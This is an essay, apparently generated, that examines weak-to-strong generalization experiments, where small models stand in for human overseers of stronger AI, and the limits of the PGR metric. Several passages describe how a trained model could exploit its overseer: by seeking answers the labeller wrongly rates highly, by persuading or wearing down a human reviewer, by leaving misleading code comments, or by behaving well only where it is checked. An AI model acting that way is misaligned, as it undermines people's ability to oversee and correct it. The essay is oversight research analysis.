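# Frozen Small-Model Supervisors as Stand-Ins for Adaptive, Tool-Assisted Human Overseers

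## How weak-to-strong experiments replace the human overseer

Developers steer AI assistants mainly by having people judge the output. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare several answers to the same request, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer the raters prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Once a system outperforms its raters at a task, the raters will make errors they cannot see, and the system will train on those errors.

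Code is the standard example. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) described an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. The example was hypothetical in December 2023 but has become less so. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of newer work, begins by noting that models already generate vast amounts of code, and treats code that people cannot parse as a real prospect.

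Researchers cannot directly test human oversight of a superhuman system if people cannot work out the right answers, because there is then nothing to compare the overseers' verdicts with. Earlier work had either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people who supervise models weaker than themselves. The OpenAI team instead used a small language model in place of the human and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system. The researchers have the correct answers, so they can score both models. OpenAI's own summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls this a simple analogy for a problem that nobody could study directly at the time.

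### The protocol

The experiment needs a task for which correct answers exist, say a set of yes/no science questions.

1. The researchers split the training questions in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, using the correct answers. (A pretrained model has only learned to predict text; fine-tuning is further training on a particular task.) This small model is the *weak supervisor*.
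2. The weak supervisor answers the second half, which it has not seen. Its answers, mistakes included, become the training labels. On yes/no tasks each label is a probability, so a hesitant yes might enter the data as 0.6.
3. The researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels. This is the *strong student*, and it never sees the correct answers.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of how well the large model can do the task when nothing is wrong with the supervision.

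They then score supervisor, student and ceiling on test questions with known answers.

The labeller in step 2 is a *frozen supervisor*, meaning that each label depends only on the item shown and the rule for labelling never changes. It produces every label before the student's training begins. An online essay that shares the paper's title, *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), compares the protocol with iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's proposal, the stronger model learns from an "amplified" version of the weaker one, whereas in the weak-to-strong protocol it learns from the weak model's unamplified labels.

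Although the student is trained to reproduce its supervisor's answers, Burns and colleagues reasoned that it could outperform the supervisor because a large pretrained model already has most of the ability the task requires. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code follows the instructions. The labels then only need to indicate the right task, and imprecise labels may be enough for that.

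To measure how far this works they defined the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling, a student trained on correct answers, gets 90%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. In an image recognition experiment from the paper, AlexNet, an old classifier with 56.6% accuracy, labelled pictures for a much better vision model. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.415.

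PGR is a ratio, so it does not measure how often the student is wrong. The student in the invented example has closed half the gap and still misses one question in four. Calculating PGR also requires the ceiling, which can only be measured with correct answers, so nobody could calculate it in the situation the experiment is meant to model.

### What the experiments found

The team used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million. They tested the models on three kinds of task: 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes/no questions on which guessing scores 50%; chess puzzles, where the model must find the best first move; and the comparison data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, where the model must predict which of two answers a human rater preferred.

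On the language tasks, students nearly always beat their supervisors. Even very weak supervisors let much larger students recover more than 20% of the gap, and GPT-4 typically recovered about half when supervised by a model at about the level of GPT-2. In chess, students recovered close to 0% of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

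The paper's best-known result comes from adding an auxiliary confidence loss to the training objective. This loss rewards the student for committing to its own answer even when that answer contradicts the label. In effect, the student trains towards a blend of the supervisor's label and its own prediction rounded to yes or no, and for the largest students the weight on their own prediction rises to three quarters. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The resulting model performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, though all its labels came from a GPT-2-level model.

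The method helped little, or did harm, where the two models were close in size. It moves the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as yes, which assumes that the classes are balanced, and the team considered this practical only for tasks with few possible answers. The method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. The best gains there came from first training the student to predict the text of the answers, without any preference labels, which added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR. PGR reached about 30 to 40% when the team also stopped training when accuracy on the correct answers peaked, a form of cheating they used only to see what was possible.

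The failure on reward modelling deserves more than a third of the weight, because it is the only one of the three tasks that comes from actual RLHF. But human raters supplied the preferences that the experiment treats as correct, and the small model is only a weaker imitation of those raters. A low PGR on this task shows that the imitation is a poor teacher, but it is much less direct evidence about how well the raters themselves would teach a model smarter than they are.

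Later work has confirmed some of these results and superseded others. EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using a small Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B, and found a positive performance gap recovered (PGR) on all 21 language datasets where the models left room for improvement. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the 21, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).

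*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the study that Anthropic's summary describes, and it reports much larger gains in PGR. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference data and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of nine AI agents then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. The agents' best method also transferred to mathematics (0.94) and, less well, to coding (0.47). When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Some of the agents' high scores on other data did not come from supervision. On mathematics, one agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was usually correct and skipped the weak supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries, but a high PGR is evidence about supervision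 only if somebody has checked that the student learned from the weak supervisor's labels.

The headline figures of 2023 are no longer the best available, but the gap to models trained on correct labels has not closed in general. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which weak labels to believe, still describes it as persistent. The stand-in for the human overseer has hardly changed. In the 2026 experiments, as Anthropic puts it, the weak model "stands in for humans". In one of the four methods that the two researchers tuned, the strong student was trained to write critiques that assist the weak supervisor, but that supervisor was still a small model.

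### Why a small model, and which differences the team named

Burns and colleagues gave practical reasons for this choice. The experiment works with any pair of models, so researchers can vary the gap between supervisor and student over many orders of magnitude, and it does not require the most expensive models. It works for any task with correct answers and needs no human participants, so results come back quickly. They also expected that a way to align GPT-4 using only GPT-3-level supervision would save human labour straight away.

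Recruiting, training and paying several hundred raters for each new training method is difficult, which is a good reason to use a small model as the supervisor instead. But the experiment then includes no direct human judgement, so any conclusion about people depends on the assumption that the small model's labels resemble, in the ways that matter, the labels people would give.

The team knew this and proposed having third-grade children supervise the strongest models of the day, to check whether the results looked qualitatively similar. In the conference version, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) instead proposed using people who label in domains outside their expertise. The 2023 paper reports no such trial. Either check would have replaced the small model with a person, but a person who only supplies labels, with no time to investigate and nobody to ask, is still close to a frozen supervisor.

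"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also discusses at length two weaknesses in the analogy between small-model supervisors and human ones. First, future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they train on enormous amounts of human text. A system trained on human labels might therefore learn to output what a human would say, errors included. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable practice at imitating small models, and the larger ones copied their supervisors' mistakes less. Second, the strong model's pretraining data contain human-level answers to many of the test tasks, or something close to them, so eliciting those answers may be artificially easy. Pretraining data would not contain such answers for tasks beyond the human level. The AlexNet experiment partly addresses this second problem, since the strong vision model had never seen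 a classification label before it was trained on its supervisor's labels, and it still beat that supervisor by a wide margin.

Both differences make the experimental results look better than they would in the real situation. Both also concern the strong student, specifically what it can imitate and what it has read. The paper discusses the supervisor much less. It says that people supervising superhuman models may make different types of errors than weak models do. It also mentions, when comparing its approach with other lines of research, that a supervisor could interact with the strong model to improve the labels. An appendix lists six assumptions behind the team's wider plan for alignment, none of them about the overseer. They cover whether base models are deceptive, how robust and how natural the learned concepts are, how gradually AI progresses, how far past human level the first useful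 systems will be, and whether alignment has to wait for a theory of human values.

The paper does not list among its disanalogies that the small model might fail to represent an *adaptive overseer*, a person who can vary effort, use tools, seek help, learn, and respond to what the overseen model says. It does not deny the possibility either. The team described its list of assumptions as incomplete and asked other researchers to find and fix new disanalogies.

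Weak-to-strong experiments leave out much of what a human overseer does. Suppose an AI agent has written a three-thousand-line change to a payment system. The weak supervisor in these experiments takes in the text and returns a number, perhaps 0.7, and it would return the same number next month. A software engineer reads the agent's summary, then opens the files that handle refunds, because the last bug was there. She doesn't understand one function, so she looks up the library's documentation and asks a second model to explain the call. She runs the tests and writes one of her own, which fails. The agent repairs the code and fluently explains why the original was almost right. This is the third such change she has reviewed this week, and she has noticed that the agent tends to suppress errors instead of reporting them, so she searches for that. With a meeting at four and a comment in the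 code saying that an earlier step has already validated the input, she spends two minutes on the last eight hundred lines and approves the change.

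## What a frozen labeller cannot represent

The engineer's verdict on the payment change depended on several inputs, while the small model's score of 0.7 depended only on the text. We can state this difference precisely by writing both labellers as functions.

### Two labelling functions

The researchers settle every label before they train the student, and each label has one input:

$$\text{label}_i = f(x_i)$$

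Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th item, for example a science question with a proposed answer, and $f$ is the fine-tuned small model, which outputs the probability of "yes". For chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues always used the small model's most likely move as the label, so the item alone determines the label there too.

For a person the function needs more inputs:

$$\text{label}_i = h_t(x_i,\; e_i,\; r_i,\; m_i)$$

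- $e_i$ is the effort she spends on the item, say in minutes.
- $r_i$ is what her tools return, such as documentation or the output of a test.
- $m_i$ is the messages she receives from an AI, either the model under review or a helper.
- $h_t$ is the rule by which she turns all of this into a verdict. The subscript $t$ stands for her experience so far, and $h_{t+1}$ may differ from $h_t$ because judging one item can change how she judges the next.

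She also influences three of the inputs by deciding when to stop reading, what to look up and whom to ask. The frozen labeller is the special case in which $t$ is fixed, effort is the same for every item, and $r$ and $m$ are empty.

A frozen labeller need not give worse labels. If the person's effort, tool results and messages depended only on the item, a single function of $x$ could capture their effect, and a small model fine-tuned on verdicts that people reached with a search engine would keep some of the benefit of the searching. A fixed function can in principle be arbitrarily accurate, but it cannot give two different labels to the same item. An adaptive overseer will, because her experience grows and because some of the messages she receives come from a model that changes as it trains. In actual experiments, the small models' $f$ is also not very accurate.

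The notation also separates two research programmes. Work on *scalable oversight* aims to improve the overseer's judgement, usually with help from AI, so it acts on $e$, $r$ and $m$. Weak-to-strong work mostly takes the labels as given and aims to improve what the student learns from them. The Alignment Forum post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* calls the two approaches orthogonal, and the essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* treats small models as provisional supervisors, to be replaced eventually by people. Another forum post, *is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, points out that weak-to-strong experiments can also be read as a model of the oversight problem itself, in which researchers could develop any method of overseeing. On that reading the missing inputs matter more, because an experiment that contains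 only $f$ cannot show an improvement that works through effort, tools or conversation.

### The abilities that drop out

**Effort.** The engineer chose to start with the refund files, whereas the small model runs the same computation on every item, whether trivial or decisive.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, observe that in practice neither the number of labels nor their quality is fixed. They priced a correct label at one unit of a fictitious currency and a small model's label at a tenth of a unit, then looked for the best way to spend different budgets. At 64 units or less, the best plan was to buy only weak labels. At 1,024 units or more, it was to buy only correct ones. At 256 to 512 units, a large batch of weak labels followed by a smaller batch of correct ones did better than either alone. The standard weak-to-strong protocol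 leaves out this choice between more labels and better ones, because it gives every item one weak label.

One method in the study shows why a labeller who finishes in advance is at a disadvantage. The method trains the student on weak labels, finds the items the student is least certain about, and buys correct labels for those. With a budget of 257 units, this gave 79% accuracy, against 77% without the selection, a difference about as large as the error bars. At 1,025 units the advantage had gone. The gain is small, but it requires someone to label items after the first stage of training. The correct labels were the datasets' own answers, so the study assigns a cost to careful judgement but doesn't show that people would provide it if they took more time.

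**Outside information.** When the engineer runs her test, she learns something that the code change did not contain. The small model has only the item and what it learned in training. Tools change how many errors a supervisor makes and also the *error structure*, meaning which items the supervisor gets wrong and how predictable those errors are. A person with documentation and a test suite will mostly make mistakes on questions that no document or test can settle.

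Students pick up some mistakes more readily than others. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with identical error rates, placing the errors on random items in one set, on the longest prompts in another, and on the items a strong model answered most confidently in a third. The students' results varied widely. A student with enough data could average out random errors, but it learned to reproduce errors that followed an easily learned pattern.

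*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which the weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, in two different worlds, but the student ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student filters out errors that its own features cannot express and inherits the rest. The proofs cover only linear students, so they are only a guide to how a fine-tuned language model would behave.

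**Questions.** The engineer can ask the agent why it removed a check, or ask a second model what a library call does. The standard protocol leaves out such messages, but a small model can receive them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models in place of human judges in two set-ups. In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it before deciding whether to accept the answer. In *debate*, two AIs compete to convince the judge. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) moved towards combining this kind of help with the training experiment. A 1.8-billion-parameter chat model labelled science questions with help from an untuned 7-billion-parameter model, which would also serve as the student, and the researchers compared the labels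 before and after the help.

So $m$ can be put back without involving people, but it is harder to know whether a small model reacts to a fluent, mistaken explanation as a person would. A message can inform the judge or merely persuade her, and the formula represents both effects with a single term.

**Experience.** After three code changes, the engineer has started to look for suppressed errors, so her standard for an acceptable change has shifted. Burns and colleagues ran one experiment, which they call bootstrapping, in which the labeller changes between rounds. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh data for a still larger one. This helped on chess, especially for the largest students. It helped a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. But the labels change between rounds only because a bigger model has taken over, not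 because any labeller has learned from the items it judged.

When a supervisor's standard changes, her earlier labels still follow the old one. If the engineer had approved 400 changes before she noticed the habit, a student trained on her verdicts would learn from a mixture of two standards unless she revised the earlier ones. Burns and colleagues never revise a label. The closest published procedure is in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025). The supervisor compares an original training example with an alternative written by the model, the better one stays in the dataset, and the researchers retrain the model from scratch. This did better than training the model directly on the comparisons, both with simulated supervisors and with people working under time limits. However, the procedure revisits an example because the model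 has written a new answer, not because the supervisor has changed her mind.

**Declining.** An overseer can say that she doesn't know. It may seem that a soft label of 0.5 already covers this, but the two have different effects on training. With the usual loss function, each labelled item pushes the student's log-odds by an amount proportional to

$$p - \text{label}$$

where $p$ is the student's current probability of "yes". If the student is at 0.95 and the label is 0.5, the difference is 0.45, and training pulls the student towards doubt. If the overseer declines, the item leaves the training set and there is no push at all. For a strong student that already knows the answer, the label of 0.5 does harm and the refusal does none.

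In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), the weak labeller has no part in deciding which of its labels are rejected. A classifier estimates the probability that the strong student model knows the answer to a question, and when that probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer instead of the weak label. The method also smooths the remaining weak labels by comparing similar questions. On a science dataset with GPT-2 as the supervisor, the student's accuracy rose from 77.9% with plain training to 83.3%.

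A person who declines to label some items will presumably drop the hard ones from the student's training data. Burns and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct moves as labels. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than a model with no fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

### A confidence level that the labeller cannot use

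The small model's labels carry some information about its uncertainty. Burns and colleagues found them typically well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of items labelled 0.7 really are "yes". But the model outputs 0.55 and moves to the next item, whereas a person who notices she is only 55% sure can go back and run another test.

Researchers can use the small model's confidence from outside to filter its labels. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the small model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were very bad, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. *Trust Functions* argues that confidence read from a model's output is often poorly calibrated on complex tasks, with wrong labels getting high scores. Its remedy is a separate small network, trained on a related dataset with known answers, that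 predicts from the weak model's internal activations whether a label is right. The smallest Qwen model averaged 52.6% on the world-knowledge benchmarks, yet 98% of the labels the network kept were correct.

The small model therefore contains a good deal of evidence about which of its answers are wrong, but the function $f$ cannot use it. Filtering recovers part of the loss by discarding doubtful labels, whereas the engineer can correct them.

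### A fixed labeller and a fixed dataset are separate assumptions

The researchers hold both the labelling rule and the list of items constant. Descriptions of the protocol often conflate the two, but researchers can vary either one while keeping the other fixed.

*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) keeps the same items but reassigns them among several specialised supervisors as the student trains, so a question may get a new label from a better-suited specialist. Each specialist remains a fixed model.

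*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps the weak model frozen, but in each round of training the strong model writes a new group of answers to every question and the weak model criticises them. A frozen copy of the strong model that sees the critique then acts as teacher for the version being trained, which has to learn to behave the same way without seeing it. The weak model never supplies a correct answer or a verdict, and the answers it criticises change as the student does.

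In the payment-system review, the agent writes new code in response to the engineer's objection, and she judges that code by a standard she did not have on Monday.

Whether the items are fixed decides whether anyone can exploit the labeller. With a fixed list, the student tries to match $f(x_i)$ on items it did not choose. It can copy the supervisor's mistakes where they happen to occur, but it has no way to go looking for more. Now let the student write the answers, and reward it for approval. Its objective becomes

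$$\text{maximise the average of } f(q, a), \quad \text{with the answer } a \text{ written by the student}$$

where $q$ is a question. Every kind of wrong answer that $f$ rates highly is now worth finding.

A low average error rate gives little protection when answers are selected by the labeller's scores. Suppose that 1% of the student's answers are wrong but score higher than any correct answer. The labeller would look excellent on a random sample. But if the developer draws $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping a bad one is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 1% for one answer, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. The assumption that the bad answers outscore all the good ones is a worst case. However, reinforcement learning is worse than this kind of selection because it also makes the student produce the bad answers more often.

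Burns and colleagues deliberately left this out. Their reward-modelling experiment ends before a developer would train an assistant on the scores: "we do not study the RL step". They left for later work whether an assistant could be safely optimised against such a student. An experiment with a frozen labeller and a fixed dataset therefore cannot show this failure, and a good score in it is no evidence against the failure.

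If the labeller stays frozen while the items change, the loophole stays open throughout training. A person may notice the pattern and close the loophole, as the engineer did with suppressed errors. But the model can also address her directly through $m$ and may learn what persuades her, a risk that does not arise with the frozen labeller.

Ordinary RLHF falls between these cases, because the reward model is fixed until the developer collects new comparisons and updates it. Between updates, the frozen labeller represents real practice fairly well, and the unrealistic part of the experiment is the fixed list of items.

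### Why PGR can fall while the student improves

The standard score causes a separate difficulty for anyone who wants to test better oversight. In the earlier invented example, a supervisor at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 90% gave a PGR of 0.5. Now give that supervisor tools and an assistant. Its labels improve to 75%, and the student trained on them reaches 81%:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{81 - 75}{90 - 75} = 0.4$$

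The student now makes 19 mistakes in a hundred where it used to make 25, and its score has gone down.

Rearranging the formula shows the cause:

$$1 - \text{PGR} = \frac{\text{ceiling} - \text{student}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Assistance halved the supervisor's gap to the ceiling, from 30 points to 15, but cut the student's gap by only 40%, from 15 points to 9. PGR falls whenever the student's gap shrinks by a smaller proportion than the supervisor's. With this assisted supervisor, any student scoring between 75% and 82.5% would outperform the original student but have a lower PGR.

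This also happens with real models. Lang and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter student under two supervisors, GPT-2 and a stronger 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the ceiling was the same with both.

| Task and training method | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions), plain training | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 0.460 |
| SciQ, plain training | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 0.448 |
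| CosmosQA (reading comprehension), confidence loss | 67.2% | 73.4% | 89.7% | 0.275 |
| CosmosQA, confidence loss | 79.1% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 0.209 |

On SciQ the student gained ten points of accuracy while PGR fell by about one hundredth. On CosmosQA it gained eight points while PGR lost almost a quarter of its value. The effect did not hold on BoolQ, where plain training gave a PGR of 0.18 under the stronger supervisor and 0.04 under the weaker one. The stronger supervisor here was a larger model, not an assisted one, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on where the improvement came from.

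Li and Cai prove a related result for linear students that learn from a mixture of supervisors. Choosing the mixture that gives the student the largest gain over its supervision can make it perform arbitrarily worse than a student trained on the best mixture, because a bad supervisor leaves more room for improvement.

Other researchers have also found limits to PGR. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models gave no meaningful insight, and reported test accuracy instead. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that PGR is invalid when the supervisor outperforms the ceiling. This is rare with small-model supervisors but could become common with people who have tools, and the formula then gives misleading values. For example, a supervisor at 92%, a student at 91% and a ceiling of 90% give a PGR of 0.5,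 although the student is worse than its supervisor.

Two alternatives leave the supervisor out of the comparison. *Trust Functions* measures "recovery" from the score of the strong model before any training on the task:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{untrained student}}$$

If the untrained student in the invented example scores 65%, recovery rises from 0.4 to 0.64 when the supervisor gets help, as it should. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses an outperforming ratio, which compares the weakly supervised student with a strong model trained only on the limited set of correct labels. A ratio below 1 means the developer would have done better without the weak labels.

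The choice of starting point can greatly change how much weak supervision appears to help. In one of the *Trust Functions* experiments, the weak teacher scored 43.1%, the untrained strong model 73.8%, the strong model trained on unfiltered weak labels 74.7%, and the ceiling was 81.2%. Recovery, measured from the untrained strong model, is 12%. PGR, measured from the weak teacher, would be 83%, because it counts the strong model's existing lead over the teacher as a gain from supervision. The student's accuracy against an unchanged ceiling is the safest figure for comparing kinds of oversight.

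### What each missing ability could change

The last column below gives the likely effect on the trained student's accuracy, compared with the same experiment under a frozen labeller.

| Missing ability | What it could change | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which items deserve effort | Label accuracy and error structure; also the items themselves, if the overseer picks which ones get a label | Either way: up if the effort goes to items she would otherwise get wrong, down if she misjudges which those are and skims them |
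| Getting outside information | Label accuracy; also error structure, since the remaining mistakes gather where no source has the answer | Up, provided the sources are sound |
| Questioning the model or a helper | Label accuracy and error structure; also the items themselves, when the model rewrites its work in reply | Either way: up if the answers inform her, down if they persuade her of something false |
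| Revising one's standards | Label accuracy and error structure | Either way: up if she learns to spot a recurring fault or closes a loophole, down if her standards drift |
| Relabelling old items | Accuracy of the labels already collected, and their consistency with new ones | Either way: it spreads the new standard to the old data, whether that standard is better or worse |
| Declining to judge | The items themselves, since some leave the training set; also the accuracy of the labels that remain | Either way: up if the discarded labels were mostly wrong, down if the student needed the hard items |

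## Three views on which way the stand-in is biased

Most of the abilities a frozen supervisor lacks could either help or hurt the student, so listing them does not settle whether experiments with one understate or overstate how well human oversight would work. Researchers have given reasons for both answers, and others hold that the experiment fixes the overseer on purpose because it studies something else. Very few of them were writing about the frozen supervisor itself. The rest were writing about labelling budgets, deceptive models, or how two research programmes fit together, so part of each position below is inferred from what they wrote.

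### Too pessimistic: the frozen supervisor as a floor

Because their students still performed below the strong ceiling, Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. One could object that this is too pessimistic because developers don't have to accept labels as bad as a small model's. A developer who doubts the verdicts on a piece of code can pay a specialist for a day, run the code, or have a second model look for bugs.

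Mallen and Belrose come closest to making this complaint. They object that Burns and colleagues never tried spending part of the budget on fewer, better labels, which often worked better in Mallen and Belrose's own tests. They define scalable oversight as the problem of getting high-quality supervision at lower cost, so weak labels are only one of the things a developer can buy. They give the example of software security, where labels that separate secure code from subtly insecure code would be extremely expensive, so a developer needs to know how few are enough. They do not claim that the frozen supervisor understates human oversight, and their results would only partly support that claim, since buying only weak labels worked best at the smallest budgets.

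In December 2023, the same month as the OpenAI paper, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues published the forum post *scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*. They describe scalable oversight as an attempt to make overseers more capable than the system they oversee and keep them ahead as it improves. The system often helps, for example by arguing against another copy of itself. The hope is that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one.

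Jan Leike, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, put rough numbers on this hope in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He reported that in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, the gap between what raters could write and what they could judge was equivalent to about two to three orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. He wanted methods that could align models up to about four orders of magnitude beyond human level. Plain weak-to-strong training might cover one of these and the ease of checking one or two, leaving one or two for scalable oversight and other methods. Leike called the four a rough educated guess, and the raters' gap comes from requests that customers sent to InstructGPT, not from work at the edge of what people can follow. But if a similar gap exists on harder work, some of the experiments leave it out. In the chess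 task, the small model had to find the best move itself, while a person overseeing a chess engine would see the engine's move and could play it out on a board.

An overseer may be useful even if it cannot label anything. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* argues that a critic need not solve the problem or find every error. Pointing out a missing condition or suggesting a boundary case to check may be enough to help the strong model use what it already knows, provided the remark is not misleading.

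Overseers can also choose where to supervise. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest training AI systems in hard fields where people can check the results, such as the design of secure cryptographic protocols, and relying on the training to carry over to other fields of similar difficulty. The standard protocol leaves out this option because the weak supervisor labels the same task on which researchers test the student. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their suggestion only postpones the harder problem, and they warn that a deceptive model could probably tell which fields people can check and behave well only there.

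Together, these researchers' points form an argument that the frozen supervisor is a floor for human overseers' performance, though none of them calls it one. A person with time, tools and helpers can always ignore them and judge the item on first impression, so she should do at least as well as a labeller who has only the item.

The argument assumes that the small model's labels are no better than a person's first impression would be, and that the person can tell when to ignore the help she gets. If a fluent explanation leads her to abandon a correct verdict, the help has made her judgment worse.

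### Too optimistic: a labeller nobody can talk round

Both assumptions can be challenged. The weak supervisor has usually been trained on correct answers to questions from the same dataset it then labels, whereas people overseeing a superhuman system will have no answer key for the tasks that matter most. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) adds that people may face data that is unfamiliar as well as complex, which would weaken their supervision further. So on some tasks the small model may label more accurately than the person it represents.

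The assumption that the engineer can tell good help from bad matters more. The abilities behind the floor argument also give the agent ways to influence her. Its summary can mislead her, and it may have written the code comment that persuaded her to skim the end of the payment change. Unlike a small model, she gets tired and can be flattered between items. She may also start to trust an agent that has been right all week, or give in after the third confident reply to the same objection.

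In RLHF, developers train the model on a human overseer's approval, so training reinforces whatever wins approval, including arguments that wear the overseer down. A student that learns from a finished list of labels has no chance to influence its supervisor this way. If RLHF does push models toward wearing overseers down, the standard experiment leaves out the most important failure. The developer would see approval rise, just as if the model were improving.

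The published warnings are narrower than this. Burns and colleagues worried about weaknesses in the analogy that lay in the student, not in how the supervisor behaves. They left optimising an assistant against the student's scores for later work, and their plan for alignment assumes either that a little of this optimisation will be enough or that researchers can make the elicited concepts robust. Leike was more worried about tasks that nobody can evaluate, where using weak-to-strong training means taking what he called a "leap of faith on generalization". Superhuman models would presumably understand when people were taking that leap, which makes it a natural moment for a model to turn on them.

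A commenter on the Radhakrishnan post went further, and expected that some scalable-oversight techniques would look good in an adversarial evaluation but that no weak-to-strong technique could. In such an evaluation, one team submits an oversight protocol and has to show that it still works when another team supplies copies of the untrusted model that try to undermine it. The commenter offered no experiment, and the prediction concerns training methods, not the stand-in. Radhakrishnan and colleagues considered the test too harsh for many weak-to-strong techniques. Some of these read the model's internal activations, so the opposing team has to be free to reshape the activations, probably far more than a real deceptive model could. Even so, they saw no clear way to be confident that the techniques would work on a model that was deceiving its overseers.

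Another comment on the post is more hopeful. If a strong student knows that its teacher prefers response B only because B contains subtle flattery, it could recognise the preference as a mistake and stop flattering, using its knowledge of the overseer's weaknesses to correct her errors. The commenter acknowledges, though, that nothing in ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a student to do this, because flattery that works earns reward.

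So the claim that the missing danger is the overseer's own responsiveness is a plausible inference. But it counts against the protocol as a whole more than against the frozen supervisor alone, because the fixed list of items protects a frozen labeller from exploitation, as explained earlier.

### Held fixed on purpose

Burns and colleagues wanted models to perform well even where people cannot supervise them reliably, rather than to improve human supervision, and they described their approach as complementary to scalable oversight. On this view, a frozen supervisor is not a flaw. If the labellers improved between training runs, nobody could tell whether the training method or the labellers had made the student better.

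Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the fullest version of the argument. Ordinary machine learning relies on a labeller who knows more than the learner, and a developer who lacks one can either strengthen the labeller or help the learner learn well from a weak one. They called these approaches orthogonal but urged researchers to treat them as one research direction and mix the methods freely. They said anyone developing a technique of one kind should compare it with techniques of the other kind, or with a hybrid.

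They sketched two hybrids:

- A rater asks the model to criticise both of its responses before she picks one, and she reports how confident she is. The developer trains a reward model on her confident choices only, or on all of them with an added loss that favours confident predictions.
- A person splits a task into parts and delegates these to copies of a model. A stronger model learns to imitate the whole arrangement, from labels to which the researchers may add noise, in the hope that it learns something more robust than an imitation.

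Leike listed eight ways to combine scalable oversight with weak-to-strong training. In one, people judge debates and the strongest model learns to extend their judgements to new debates. In another, the developer trains a model with scalable oversight and then checks it against a reward model trained on human labels with weak-to-strong training.

Researchers disagree about how weak-to-strong training relates to scalable oversight. Mallen and Belrose count it as a form of scalable oversight, while *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) treats scalable oversight as an approach to weak-to-strong generalisation in which the weak party supplies the reward. Burns and colleagues noted that their set-up could be used to compare scalable-oversight methods. They also likened it to *sandwiching*, in which non-experts, helped by a model, try to match the judgements of experts, who then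 check the results. So the set-up does not require a frozen supervisor, though they chose to use one in their experiments.

The choice also had a practical reason in 2023. Scalable oversight needs a weak model that can at least follow basic instructions, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought the models of the day were only barely capable enough for its techniques to work. Research on generalisation is most interesting when the gap between supervisor and student is large. The gap between a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4 is very large, but such a supervisor was far too weak to benefit from a critique or a debate. The group therefore advised studying the two approaches in somewhat different settings for the time being.

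*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* tested an early hybrid. In its debate procedure, two auxiliary models argue for and against a proposed answer over several rounds. A weak model reads their final explanations and judges whether the answer is correct, and these judgments become the training labels.

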